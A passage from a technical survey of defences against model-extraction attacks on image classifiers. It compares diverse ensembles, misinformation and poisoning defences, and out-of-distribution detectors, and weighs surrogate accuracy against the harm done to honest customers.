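$$\mathrm{DivLoss}(x')=\log\sum_{a<b}\exp\Big(\cos\big(f_a(x'),f_b(x')\big)\Big).$$

Five models form ten pairs. If all five assign probability 1 to "truck" for an image of a kitchen, every cosine is 1 and the loss is about 3.30. If each assigns probability 1 to a different class, every cosine is 0 and the loss is at its minimum, about 2.30. Outlier exposure trains a model to give uncertain predictions on outliers, whereas here each model's prediction can be fully confident as long as the other models give different answers. The task needs at least as many classes as models, because otherwise some models'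 predictions must overlap.

### The secret rule that picks a model

An attacker must not be able to work out the rule for choosing a model, and small changes to an image must not alter the choice. An ordinary cryptographic hash, which turns data into an unpredictable number, fails the second condition. Changing a single pixel would change the number, so an attacker could send slight variations of an image, collect answers from all five models and average them.

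Kariyappa and colleagues instead use a small classifier trained on an unrelated task. For photographs, the task is reading house numbers. This network assigns a digit to every image, whether it shows a house number or a cat, and usually assigns the same digit after someone rotates or brightens the image. The digit $c$ and its probability $p$ determine the hash value, and the remainder after division by $N$ selects the model:

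$$H(x)=m\,c+\Big\lfloor\frac{Mp-1}{M-1}\,m\Big\rfloor,\qquad \text{index}=1+\big(H(x)\bmod N\big).$$

Here $M=10$ is the number of digits, and $m=2$ splits each digit into a less confident and a more confident half. If the network assigns a kitchen photograph the digit 7 with 80% probability, the hash value is 15 and model 1 answers. At 50% probability, the value is 14 and model 5 answers. The attacker doesn't know the network's architecture or its training data. An owner could make the rule harder to guess by training the network on private data.

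The choice of model hardly matters for an in-distribution image, because the five models nearly always agree, but it determines the label of an attacker's image. Two similar images of kitchens may go to different models and be labelled "truck" and "frog". A surrogate learns by finding patterns that similar images share, and here the pattern depends partly on how much a kitchen resembles a house number. To copy these answers exactly, the surrogate would have to learn five classifiers and the rule for switching between them, which wouldn't help it tell trucks from frogs.

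Most of the protection comes from the diversity term. When Kariyappa and colleagues trained five models without it but kept the secret rule, the Knockoff Nets surrogate for CIFAR-10 reached 84.3% accuracy, compared with 85.4% against an undefended model and 68.5% against the diverse ensemble. Ordinary networks trained on the same data tend to make similar guesses about unfamiliar images, so switching between them does little to confuse the attacker.

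### How well the ensemble resists copying

The table gives surrogate accuracy when the attacker sees only hard labels. Each Knockoff Nets attack used up to 50,000 queries, and the attacker's network had the same architecture as the protected model.

| Task | Knockoff Nets queries | Knockoff Nets, no defence | Knockoff Nets, ensemble | Jacobian-based, no defence | Jacobian-based, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
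| Digits (MNIST) | Clothing | 61.2% | 41.3% | 81.5% | 72.6% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | Digits | 28.6% | 15.6% | 71.0% | 66.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 73.6% | 55.0% | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 28.5% | 24.7% | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| Flowers-17 | Indoor scenes | 56.3% | 28.7% | 11.8% | 11.0% |

Against Knockoff Nets, the ensemble nearly halves surrogate accuracy on flowers and lowers it by 19 points on CIFAR-10, where the surrogate still classifies more than half of the images correctly. On CIFAR-100 the drop is less than four points, partly because the undefended surrogate reaches only 28.5% when trained on hard labels. With soft labels, the ensemble lowers its accuracy from 53.0% to 41.2%.

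The ensemble has almost no effect on the Jacobian-based attack on three of the five tasks. On digits and clothing, where the attack works, the effect is modest and the surrogates keep most of their accuracy. Jacobian-based queries stay close to real images, so most of them fall in regions where the five models agree. On photographs, the attack is too weak to need a defence.

Benign users lose very little accuracy. The defender's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and changed by less than 0.1 points on the other tasks. A customer with an unusual photograph probably fares better than under Adaptive Misinformation, because the answer still comes from a model that has learned the right classes. The defence needs five times the training and storage, but answering a query takes little extra computation, since only one of the five models runs and the hash network adds about 2.5%.

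The training requires sample OOD data, and Dziedzic and colleagues object that both this defence and Adaptive Misinformation assume knowledge of the attacker's data that an owner rarely has. Kariyappa and colleagues had already offered evidence against this objection, since their models also disagreed on the attackers' queries, which came from different datasets than the training outliers. This evidence is weaker for CIFAR-10, because the outliers came from Tiny Images, the large collection from which the pictures in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were selected, so the defender trained on the same kind of image that the attacker later sent. The digit experiment is a better test, because the outliers were Japanese characters and the attacker sent images of clothing.

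### Adaptive Misinformation measured again

Kariyappa and colleagues also tested Adaptive Misinformation, setting its threshold so that benign users got the same accuracy as with the ensemble. Against Knockoff Nets with soft labels, it lowered the surrogate's accuracy from 90.2% to 83.5% on digits, from 85.4% to 77.2% on CIFAR-10, from 34.8% to 27.5% on clothing and from 53.0% to 51% on CIFAR-100. The defence was strong only on flowers, where it cut surrogate accuracy from 69.9% to 27.2%, slightly below the ensemble's 30.2%.

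These results look much worse than the original claim of a drop of up to 40% for a loss of under half a point. Two of the three researchers had designed Adaptive Misinformation, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the gap. Part of the gap arises because 40% was the largest drop originally claimed, and the new tests found an equally large drop on flowers.

Different attack data could explain some of the rest. In the new study, the attacker queried the digit classifier with pictures of clothing instead of handwritten letters. Clothing looks much less like the defender's outliers, which were handwritten Japanese characters, than letters do, so the classifier may have had more trouble recognising it as unfamiliar.

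But a later test with letters gave an even worse result. *Isolation and Induction* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2023) again used letters as queries and Japanese characters as outliers. The digit surrogate still reached 98.6% accuracy against Adaptive Misinformation with soft labels and 97.1% with hard labels, and the diverse ensemble defended no better. Letters may be too similar to digits. A handwritten O looks like a zero and an S like a five, so a confident classifier will label many letters as it would label real digits. *Isolation and Induction* also used a larger network than the original study.

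For the photograph tasks, how much accuracy the owner will give up seems to matter more. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's queries came from CIFAR-100 in both studies, so a change of data cannot explain the result. Wu and colleagues measured Adaptive Misinformation at three fixed losses of defender accuracy, so the effect is visible. All results in the table are for Knockoff Nets with soft labels.

| Task and queries | Study | Defender accuracy lost | Surrogate, no defence | Surrogate, Adaptive Misinformation |
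|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, queried with CIFAR-100 | Guo and colleagues | 0.4 points | 79.6% | 75.3% |
| | Kariyappa and colleagues | about 0.5 points | 85.4% | 77.2% |
| | Wu and colleagues | 1 point | 85.2% | 77.1% |
| | Wu and colleagues | 2 points | 85.2% | 72.9% |
| | Wu and colleagues | 5 points | 85.2% | 57.6% |
| CIFAR-100, queried with CIFAR-10 | Kariyappa and colleagues | about 0 points | 53.0% | 51% |
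| | Wu and colleagues | 1 point | 52.0% | 39.8% |
| | Guo and colleagues | 1.6 points | 50.9% | 24.1% |
| | Wu and colleagues | 2 points | 52.0% | 33.0% |
| | Wu and colleagues | 5 points | 52.0% | 19.4% |

The three studies agree closely on CIFAR-10, where the surrogate still reaches 75% to 77% if the owner gives up no more than a point of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble barely reduces accuracy for benign users, so matching its accuracy meant setting Adaptive Misinformation's threshold at a level where it misled hardly anyone. Adaptive Misinformation protects that task much better when the owner can give up one or two points. The comparison is therefore fair for an owner who will accept no loss, but it understates how useful Adaptive Misinformation is to one who will accept a small loss.

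Singling out suspicious queries does help. When Wu and colleagues instead mixed a random wrong class into every answer, at a loss of five points, the CIFAR-10 surrogate reached 74.2% accuracy, compared with 57.6% for Adaptive Misinformation. Their own defence offered a better trade-off than either, holding the surrogate to 61.8% at a loss of only one point. It multiplies every answer by a fixed matrix that moves probability from each class to the others, without checking whether the query is OOD. One such matrix left only about 23% of the probability on the original class. But the defence aims to keep that class the most probable, so an attacker who uses only the top label should still receive mostly unaltered labels. Their comparison used only soft labels and did not include the diverse ensemble.

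### Training one model to be a bad teacher

Guo and colleagues wanted a defence that adds no work when customers send queries. Their method, Isolation and Induction, trains a single model whose answers are correct but hard to learn from. During training, the owner keeps a stand-in for the attacker's network, $S$, next to the protected model $f$. The total loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ben}}+\gamma_1\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{iso}}+\gamma_2\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ind}}.$$

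The benign loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ben}}$ is ordinary cross-entropy on the labelled training images. The isolation loss applies to the same images and, like Prediction Poisoning, aims to turn the attacker's training steps off course:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{iso}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\Big[\cos\big(f(x)^{T}G,\;y^{T}G\big)\Big].$$

$G$ is the matrix of derivatives that Prediction Poisoning uses, computed for the stand-in. The product $y^TG$ is the training step that the true label would cause, and $f(x)^TG$ is the step that the protected model's answer causes. Minimising the cosine between the two steps pushes them towards opposite directions. Prediction Poisoning searches for such an answer for each query, while here the protected model learns to produce it directly.

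The induction loss applies to outliers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ind}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ig}}+\beta\,\big\|\nabla_{\theta_S}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ig}}\big\|,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ig}}=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\mathrm{out}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(S(x'),f(x'))\big].$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal. If the protected model's answer matches what the attacker's network would output, the attacker learns nothing from it. The second part of the loss penalises answers that would cause a large training step. Guo and colleagues leave the stand-in untrained, with random parameters. Such a network gives similar answers to very different images, so the loss probably pushes the protected model towards bland answers on outliers, much as outlier exposure does.

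The three losses conflict because an attacker normally learns something correct from a correct answer. When two of the losses push the parameters in opposing directions, the training procedure removes the part of one step that works against the other. The two defensive losses, isolation and induction, each had little effect alone. On CIFAR-10 with soft labels, surrogate accuracy was 79.6% without a defence, 75.2% with isolation, 78.4% with induction and 69.5% with both.

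Guo and colleagues compared five protected models under the Knockoff Nets attack. Each cell in the table gives surrogate accuracy with soft labels, then with hard labels.

| Task | No defence | Prediction Poisoning | Adaptive Misinformation | Diverse ensemble | Isolation and Induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.4 / 98.8% | 99.3 / 99.1% | 98.6 / 97.1% | 98.9 / 97.4% | 89.0 / 95.9% |
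| Clothing | 71.6 / 58.0% | 68.8 / 44.6% | 20.8 / 14.2% | 21.4 / 15.9% | 20.1 / 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6 / 69.6% | 70.3 / 65.1% | 75.3 / 63.1% | 72.3 / 62.3% | 69.5 / 60.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.9 / 27.4% | 37.4 / 18.6% | 24.1 / 16.0% | 43.8 / 20.5% | 9.7 / 22.0% |

Isolation and Induction gives the lowest surrogate accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons. Its most impressive result is on CIFAR-100, where a surrogate trained on soft labels reached 9.7% accuracy. But an attacker can always discard the probabilities and keep the top class, which raises the accuracy to 22.0%. If attackers use whichever kind of label works better, Isolation and Induction still gives the lowest surrogate accuracy on every task, but it beats the best alternative by less than three percentage points.

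The gap between soft and hard labels can be far larger. When Guo and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with VGG-16, an older type of network, the surrogate reached 15.2% with soft labels and 66.4% with hard labels. Hard labels help the surrogate more because the losses make the probabilities misleading or bland, but no term requires the top class to be wrong. Even a nearly flat answer to an outlier has a top class, which seems to retain much of what the model has learned.

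Like the ensemble, the method does little against Jacobian-based queries. On clothing, surrogate accuracy fell from 71.1% to 70.8% with soft labels and from 67.8% to 65.0% with hard labels. The method helped more on digits, where it reduced soft-label surrogate accuracy from 73.0% to 57.9%. Adaptive Misinformation and the ensemble left the attacker with more accurate digit surrogates than no defence did, at 81.2% and 79.3%.

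Guo and colleagues' method took about 12 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 8.7 times for the ensemble and 3.5 times for Adaptive Misinformation. The trained model answers queries as quickly as an undefended one, whereas the other defences took between 2 and 25 times as long. Defender accuracy dropped by about half a point or less on three tasks and by 1.1 points on CIFAR-100. The method also needs sample OOD data, for which Guo and colleagues used Japanese characters in the two greyscale tasks and a reduced version of ImageNet for photographs.

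Because the defence works inside the protected model, an owner can add Adaptive Misinformation to it. Doing so reduced the accuracy of the hard-label surrogate for CIFAR-100 from 22.0% to 12.5%, which suggests that false labels provide protection that bland ones do not.

### Random answers and random inputs

*MisGUIDE* (Gurve, Behera and colleagues, 2024) uses a detector to decide whether a query is OOD. If it is, the service returns random scores with probability $p$ and the true answer with probability $1-p$. Customers whose images the detector flags by mistake therefore have some chance of a correct answer, which they would not have under Adaptive Misinformation.

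The detector needs no sample OOD data. It is a Vision Transformer, a type of image network, which Gurve and colleagues took from ImageNet pretraining and fine-tuned on the protected task. The network turns each image into a list of 1,024 numbers, $z$. For each class $c$, the owner computes the mean $\mu_c$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ of these lists over the training images. A query counts as OOD if its distance to the nearest class exceeds a threshold:

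$$\min_c\;(z-\mu_c)^{T}\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)>t.$$

Gurve and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with $p=0.7$ against data-free attacks. Under DisGUIDE, one of these attacks, surrogate accuracy fell from 94.2% to 24.3% with soft labels and from 87.5% to 27.3% with hard labels. These drops are much larger than those the ensemble or Isolation and Induction achieved against Knockoff Nets, but the attacks differ, and generated images are often easier to recognise as OOD than real photographs.

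Defender accuracy also fell further, from 95.5% to 91.8%, which nearly doubles the number of mistakes that benign users see. If the benign images that the detector flags are no harder to classify than the others, a loss of this size means that it flags roughly 6% of benign images. In the same tests, Adaptive Misinformation left even weaker surrogates, at 13% to 23% accuracy, but defender accuracy was only 77.2%. Because the two defences reduced defender accuracy by such different amounts, the comparison cannot show which is better.

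An attacker can also undo partial randomness by repeating a query, if the service draws afresh for every request. With ten classes and $p=0.7$, a flagged image gets the protected model's own label about 37% of the time and each other label about 7% of the time, so enough repeats reveal the model's own label. Another weakness is that the fine-tuned Vision Transformer used in the defence classifies CIFAR-10 with over 98% accuracy, which is better than the model it protects. An owner who can afford to run it for every query might prefer to sell its predictions instead.

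A 2023 method avoids both the detector and the outliers by adding randomness to the input. Wang, Shen and colleagues, in *Defending against Data-Free Model Extraction by Distributionally Robust Defensive Training*, use a small network $h$ that alters each image slightly before the protected model classifies it. The alteration depends on the image and on random noise $\epsilon$. Training teaches both networks to leave the answers to ordinary images nearly unchanged:

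$$\min_{f,h}\;\max_{\mu\ \text{near}\ \mu_0}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+h(x,\epsilon)),y\big)+\gamma\,\big\|f(x+h(x,\epsilon))-f(x)\big\|_1\Big].$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the distribution of the training images, and $\mu$ is any distribution close to it. In practice, the training procedure moves each training image two small steps in a direction that makes it harder to classify, then trains on the result. "Distributionally robust" means optimised for the worst nearby case. This gives some protection to customers whose photographs differ a little from the training set, which the other schemes mostly don't provide. The training doesn't constrain the answers for images far from the training set, so the random alteration can change those answers considerably.

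The noise is especially harmful to attacks that estimate derivatives through the protected model. The attacker changes an image by a tiny amount, say 0.001, and divides the resulting change in the loss by 0.001. If the noise alone shifts the loss by 0.01, the estimate is off by 10. On CIFAR-10, the noise reduced the accuracy of Truong and colleagues' soft-label attack from 87.4% to 51.7%, and the defender's accuracy from 94.9% to 94.2%.

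Hard labels again weaken the defence. DFMS, the attack built for hard labels, doesn't need that derivative, so the defence can hurt it only by changing the top class. The accuracy of its surrogates fell from 84.7% to 76.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.6% to 59.3% on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues also found that the method protects less when the attacker's queries resemble the training data, because the networks are trained not to alter such images.

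*Training a Secure Model Against Data-Free Model Extraction* (Wang et al., 2024) describes a related method, which trains the protected model so that small changes to its parameters, rather than to its input, alter its behaviour a lot on OOD images but only a little on training images. Wang et al. use simulated OOD data and test the defence against data-free attacks with both soft and hard labels.

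### Marking the copies that the detector misses

All these schemes work best against attackers who lack in-distribution data. *Categorical Inference Poisoning* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that the attacker has plenty of suitable images and queries. Its defence gives different wrong answers to different categories of query, and is meant to leave a mark on any surrogate it cannot spoil.

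It begins with an energy score, which in its usual form is computed from the classifier's raw scores $z_k$:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

Energy is low when at least one raw score is high. It keeps information that MSP loses, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. With two classes, raw scores of 3 and 0 give the same MSP as 13 and 10, about 95%, but the energies are about −3 and −13. An owner can calculate energy from an ordinary classifier without any sample OOD data.

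The defence treats queries above a certain energy as OOD. Among these, it alters the answers strongly for queries with the highest energy and weakly for the others, which does less damage to the answers for borderline images.

A second score identifies which of the queries that pass as in-distribution are difficult for the classifier. The answers to these queries plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern of behaviour that a surrogate learns from its training labels. The owner can later test a suspected copy for that pattern. An attacker with good data may therefore get an accurate surrogate that contains evidence of the theft.

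Zhang and colleagues report that the defence works against Knockoff Nets and data-free attacks, and that it does better than Deceptive Perturbations and DAWN, an earlier watermarking scheme, against attackers with sufficient in-distribution data. They also report that it preserves the protected model's accuracy. Hiding the backdoor in difficult images makes sense for preserving accuracy, since the classifier would have got many of them wrong anyway. But honest customers send difficult images too, and some will receive an answer that the owner chose in order to mark stolen copies.

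## How well can a detector tell an attacker's query from a benign one?

A detector's detection rate is the share of attack queries it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of benign queries it flags. A detector that flagged 30% of all queries at random would have a rate of about 30% for both, so a high detection rate is little evidence that a detector can tell the two kinds of query apart unless its false-alarm rate is much lower.

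A stricter threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The AUROC measures how well the detector separates attack queries from benign ones across all thresholds. In practice, an owner has to pick one threshold, and a common choice is to let 95% of benign queries pass, which sets the false-alarm rate at 5%. The owner can set this threshold using only in-distribution images, without knowing anything about attackers, but the resulting detection rate depends on what attackers send.

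### Scores other than the maximum softmax probability

MSP is low whenever two classes compete for the top place, even if the image clearly belongs to the task. ODIN, a method from 2017, changes the score in two ways. It first divides the classifier's raw scores $z_k$ by a temperature $T$, often 1,000, before applying the softmax:

$$S_k(x)=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At such a high temperature, all $K$ probabilities are close to $1/K$, but their small differences still rank the images. The largest probability is approximately

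$$\max_k S_k(x)\approx\frac1K\Big(1+\frac{z_{\max}-\bar z}{T}\Big),$$

where $\bar z$ is the average raw score. The ranking therefore depends on how far the top score is above the average, and a single strong rival matters much less.

ODIN then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top class's probability, and scores the altered image. The shift usually raises that probability more for in-distribution images than for OOD images, which widens the gap between their scores. This step requires computing a derivative and running the network a second time for every query.

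The energy score, which Categorical Inference Poisoning uses, is also calculated from the raw scores. The table compares the three on two invented images sent to a ten-class classifier.

| Image | Raw scores | MSP | Top score minus average | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat that looks a little like a dog | 10 for cat, 9 for dog, 0 for the rest | 73% | 8.1 | −10.3 |
| A kitchen | 3.5 for truck, 0 for the rest | 79% | 3.2 | −3.7 |

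MSP ranks the kitchen as more familiar than the cat because the kitchen has no strong second class. The other two detection scores rank the cat as more familiar because its raw class scores are much higher.

The Mahalanobis distance, which MisGUIDE's detector also computes, is the distance from an image's features to the nearest class average. MisGUIDE uses a separate covariance matrix for each class, while the original method uses one matrix for all classes. A later variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to the average of the whole training set, so features that vary a lot but have little to do with the classes count for less.

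### A detector trained on sample outliers

An owner can also train a separate network to tell the training images from sample outliers. Atli and colleagues built such a detector for each of the five protected models they had attacked with Knockoff Nets. They trained each detector as a binary classifier on the protected model's training images and 90,000 ImageNet photographs. They then tested it with the protected model's test images as benign queries and 10,000 other ImageNet photographs as attack queries.

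The detector's design was chosen by comparing networks on the bird task. An 18-layer network trained from scratch detected 86% of attack queries and passed 83% of benign ones. A 101-layer network pretrained on ImageNet reached 93% on both, and a 152-layer network did no better. In the pretrained networks, only a new final layer was trained, which takes minutes on an ordinary processor once the owner has computed the features.

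The table compares the 101-layer detector with three standard scores, each set to pass 95% of benign queries.

| Task | Trained detector: attack queries detected / benign queries passed | MSP: detected | ODIN: detected | Mahalanobis: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects (Caltech, 256 classes) | 63% / 56% | 13% | 11% | 5% |
| Birds | 93% / 93% | 39% | 43% | 12% |
| Retina scans | 99% / 99% | 5% | 49% | 99% |
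| Traffic signs | 99% / 99% | 77% | 94% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% / 96% | 33% | 60% | 91% |

The trained detector is clearly better than the standard scores on birds and at least slightly better on three other tasks. None of those scores is reliable across tasks. Mahalanobis distance nearly matches the trained detector on retina scans but detects only 12% of attack queries on birds. MSP detects 5% of attack queries on retina scans while flagging 5% of benign ones, which is no better than flagging at random. The retina classifier is right only 71% of the time, so it probably gives many real scans low confidence too.

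All four methods fail on general objects. The trained detector misses more than a third of attack queries and flags 44% of benign ones. At that false-alarm rate, MSP and ODIN detect 87% and 88% of attack queries, but no business could return wrong labels to 44% of its customers' queries. The methods fail because ImageNet contains 42% of the Caltech classes, and a detector cannot tell an attacker's photograph of a dog from a customer's. Atli and colleagues conclude that detection suits services with a specific task, such as reading traffic signs, better than general-purpose classifiers.

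Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022) object in *HODA* that this detector was trained on the same distribution that the attacker used, which they call "an unrealistic assumption in practice". Atli and colleagues had also tested the detector against an attacker who sent 20,000 photographs from another public collection, OpenImages. The rates stayed the same on four tasks and changed to 61% and 59% on general objects. This answers part of the objection, since the detector doesn't depend on having seen the attacker's exact dataset. But both collections consist of everyday photographs, so the test doesn't show how the detector would handle generated images or an attacker who collected only pictures of birds.

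The high rates on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs may also arise simply because the detector learned to recognise blur. Atli and colleagues enlarged the images in both sets from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 for their pretrained networks, which made them much blurrier than ImageNet photographs. If the detector relies on blur, an attacker could get past it by shrinking each photograph and enlarging it again.

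False alarms from a trained detector probably reduce accuracy for customers more than the same number of false alarms from MSP. MSP mostly flags images that the protected model would misclassify anyway. The trained detector does not use the protected model's confidence, so it may flag many images that the model classifies correctly. If flagged bird photographs are no harder to classify than the others, returning wrong labels for 7% of benign queries lowers defender accuracy from 77.2% to about 72%. Under the same assumption, accuracy on general objects would fall from 74.6% to about 42%.

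### When customers' images come from another source

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, tested both the usual in-distribution customers and customers whose images show the right classes but come from a different dataset. For the MNIST digit classifier, they used USPS, a collection of smaller and noisier digits. For CIFAR-10, they used STL-10, a set of photographs with nearly the same classes, and removed the monkey images because CIFAR-10 has no monkey class.

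The false positive rate that the study reports for each score is almost certainly the share of benign queries mistaken for attacks. Mei and colleagues write that benign queries count as positive, which would make the false positives attack queries that get through, but their other results fit the opposite convention. They also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which for a random detector equals the share of positives in the test data. The clothing test used 10,000 benign images and 60,000 attack images, so a random detector would score about 14% if benign queries were positive and 86% if attack queries were. MSP was only slightly better than random there, with an AUROC of 60%, and its area of 90% is close to the 86% expected if attack queries were positive.

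On that reading, the last two columns of the table give the false-alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of attack queries. The AUROC is the same under either convention.

| Classifier | Benign queries | Attack queries | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy | False alarms, MSP | False alarms, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | MNIST | Clothing | 98.7% | 99.5% | 5.3% | 2.2% |
| Digits | USPS | Clothing | 81.9% | 83.1% | 56.8% | 53.1% |
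| Clothing | FashionMNIST | Digits | 59.9% | 71.0% | 90.6% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.1% | 90.5% | 34.5% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | 77.4% | 80.2% | 57.8% | 58.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 76.8% | 77.2% | 60.1% | 65.2% |
| Flowers | Flowers-17 | Indoor scenes | 84.4% | 87.6% | 51.2% | 63.5% |

A change in the source of customers' images hurts detection more than the choice of score does. Both digit rows use the same attack queries, so the threshold that catches 95% of them is also the same. At that threshold, MSP flags 5% of customers' digits from MNIST and 57% of those from USPS. For CIFAR-10, a similar change raises the rate from 34% to 58%. A customer who photographs cats and trucks with a different camera could therefore get a wrong answer more than half the time.

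The clothing rows show that images that look very different to a person can still get similar scores. MSP ranks a handwritten digit as more suspicious than a piece of clothing only 60% of the time, because the clothing classifier is often confident about digits or unsure about clothes.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard benchmark for OOD detection, includes a separate task in which a blurry photograph of a dog counts as in-distribution for a classifier trained to recognise dogs, because the correct label is still "dog". The task adds corrupted images, drawings and newly collected photographs to the benign test images, and all the detectors tested had serious difficulty with it.

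### Attack queries that are close to the task

OOD researchers distinguish far-OOD images, such as digits sent to an animal classifier, from near-OOD images, which resemble the classifier's training images but belong to none of its classes. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images in OpenOOD come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small ImageNet pictures. The table gives the average AUROC on near-OOD images.

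| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| ODIN | 82.9% | 79.9% | 74.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 58.7% | 55.4% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 80.2% | 77.0% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 88.3% | not tested |

Replacing MSP with one of the other scores gains at most two points. The Mahalanobis distance does much worse than MSP when there are many classes, although its relative variant corrects this. Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods, and none was best on every dataset. They also note that the original studies of ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance tuned their settings on the same OOD images they used for testing, which makes a method look better than it would be against an unknown attacker.

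Outlier exposure, the training method behind Adaptive Misinformation, helps much more, but the benefit depends on the outliers resembling the images the detector must catch. The CIFAR experiments used outliers from ImageNet categories absent from the test images. For CIFAR-100, outlier exposure raised the AUROC by 8 points on near-OOD images but by less than 4 on far-OOD images such as digits and textures. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, it raised the AUROC by 1.5 points on near-OOD images and lowered it by about one point on far-OOD ones.

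MSP's AUROC of 88% on CIFAR-10 is close to the 89% that Mei and colleagues measured, but both figures can make detection look better than it is. On the same benchmark, *AOE* (2026) reports that when MSP catches 95% of near-OOD images, its false-alarm rate is 48% on CIFAR-10 and 55% on CIFAR-100. An owner who wanted to catch nearly every attack query would therefore mislead customers on about half of their queries.

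Larger networks have greatly improved far-OOD detection. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested eight ImageNet classifiers with 21 scores each. The table shows the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate for ResNet-50, an older network, and EVA02-L, a newer one trained on much more data. Each figure uses the score that worked best on that set.

| OOD images | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L |
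|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 55.1% | 94.2% |
| NINCO (hand-checked images from outside ImageNet's classes) | 40.6% | 83.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 19.8% | 35.0% |

The last row is a new and much harder test. Rozumnyi and colleagues searched ImageNet's validation set for pictures that show none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish, but is labelled "electric ray". Three annotators confirmed 655 such pictures, using reverse image searches and descriptions from a language model. Because these pictures passed ImageNet's original checks, they have the same style and quality as the in-distribution images, and a detector can tell them apart only by what they show.

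The best of the eight classifiers detected 35.6% of the attacker's queries. The choice of score made little difference. With EVA02-L, MSP detected 29.5%, energy 32.8%, and the Mahalanobis distance 33.3%. Even these figures are slightly optimistic for a defender, because they rely on picking the best score after seeing the results, which a model owner who doesn't know what attackers will send cannot do.

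Vision-language models, which compare images with written descriptions, did better when they also had a list of things outside the task. The score is the share of an image's total similarity that belongs to the task's class names:

$$s(x)=\frac{\sum_{c} a(x,t_c)}{\sum_{c} a(x,t_c)+\sum_{m} a(x,\hat t_m)}.$$

Here $a$ measures how well image $x$ matches a piece of text, the $t_c$ are the class names, and the $\hat t_m$ are names of other things. For each of the 1,000 classes, a language model generated the names of 20 similar things that ImageNet doesn't include. The best model detected 48.8% of the OOD images using these names and a general dictionary of nouns and adjectives, and 94% using the correct names of the 522 things in the test images.

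The models can therefore recognise that most of these images belong to other classes, provided that someone has named those classes in advance. An owner with a narrow task could do this fairly well. For example, the owner of a service that recognises 200 bird species could list the thousands of other species, and a detector could then flag photographs of them. The owner of a general-purpose service would have to anticipate a far wider range of pictures.

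Near-OOD queries tend to be both the ones detectors most often miss and the most useful to an attacker, so they matter more to a defender than their number suggests. Truong and colleagues found that near-OOD CIFAR-100 images trained a better surrogate than handwritten digits did.

### Who receives the wrong answers?

Detection rates are measured separately for attack and benign queries, but attackers are usually a small minority of users, so most flagged queries can be benign. Suppose that a bird-identification service receives a million queries, 1% of them from an attacker, and uses the trained detector of Atli and colleagues. The detector flags 93% of the 10,000 attack queries (9,300) and 7% of the 990,000 benign queries (69,300), so honest customers receive about 88% of the wrong labels.

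In general, if a share $\pi$ of queries are attacks, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $a$, the share of wrong answers that go to benign users is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,a}{\pi d+(1-\pi)\,a}.$$

The table applies this to detectors from the study by Atli and colleagues, again with a million queries and 1% attacks.

| Detector and task | Attack queries misled | Benign queries misled | Share of wrong answers going to benign users |
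|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector, traffic signs | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| Trained detector, birds | 9,300 | 69,300 | 88% |
| MSP, birds | 3,900 | 49,500 | 93% |
| Trained detector, general objects | 6,300 | 435,600 | 99% |

Even a detector that is right 99% of the time can cause as many benign queries as attack queries to get wrong labels. On the bird task, if the false-alarm rate fell from 7% to about 0.1% with no loss of detection, benign users would receive only a tenth of all wrong labels. None of the single-query detectors discussed here comes close to that performance.

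This result depends heavily on the assumption that attack queries make up 1% of traffic. A Knockoff Nets attack of 50,000 queries would be 1% of the traffic at a service that handles five million queries over the same period, but half the traffic at one that handles 100,000. In the second case, the bird detector would flag 46,500 attack queries and 3,500 benign ones, so only 7% of the wrong answers would go to honest users. Between attacks, the false alarms continue and all the wrong answers go to honest users. An owner could reduce this harm by switching the defence on only for accounts whose queries look suspicious when taken together.

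### A wrong answer compared with a refusal

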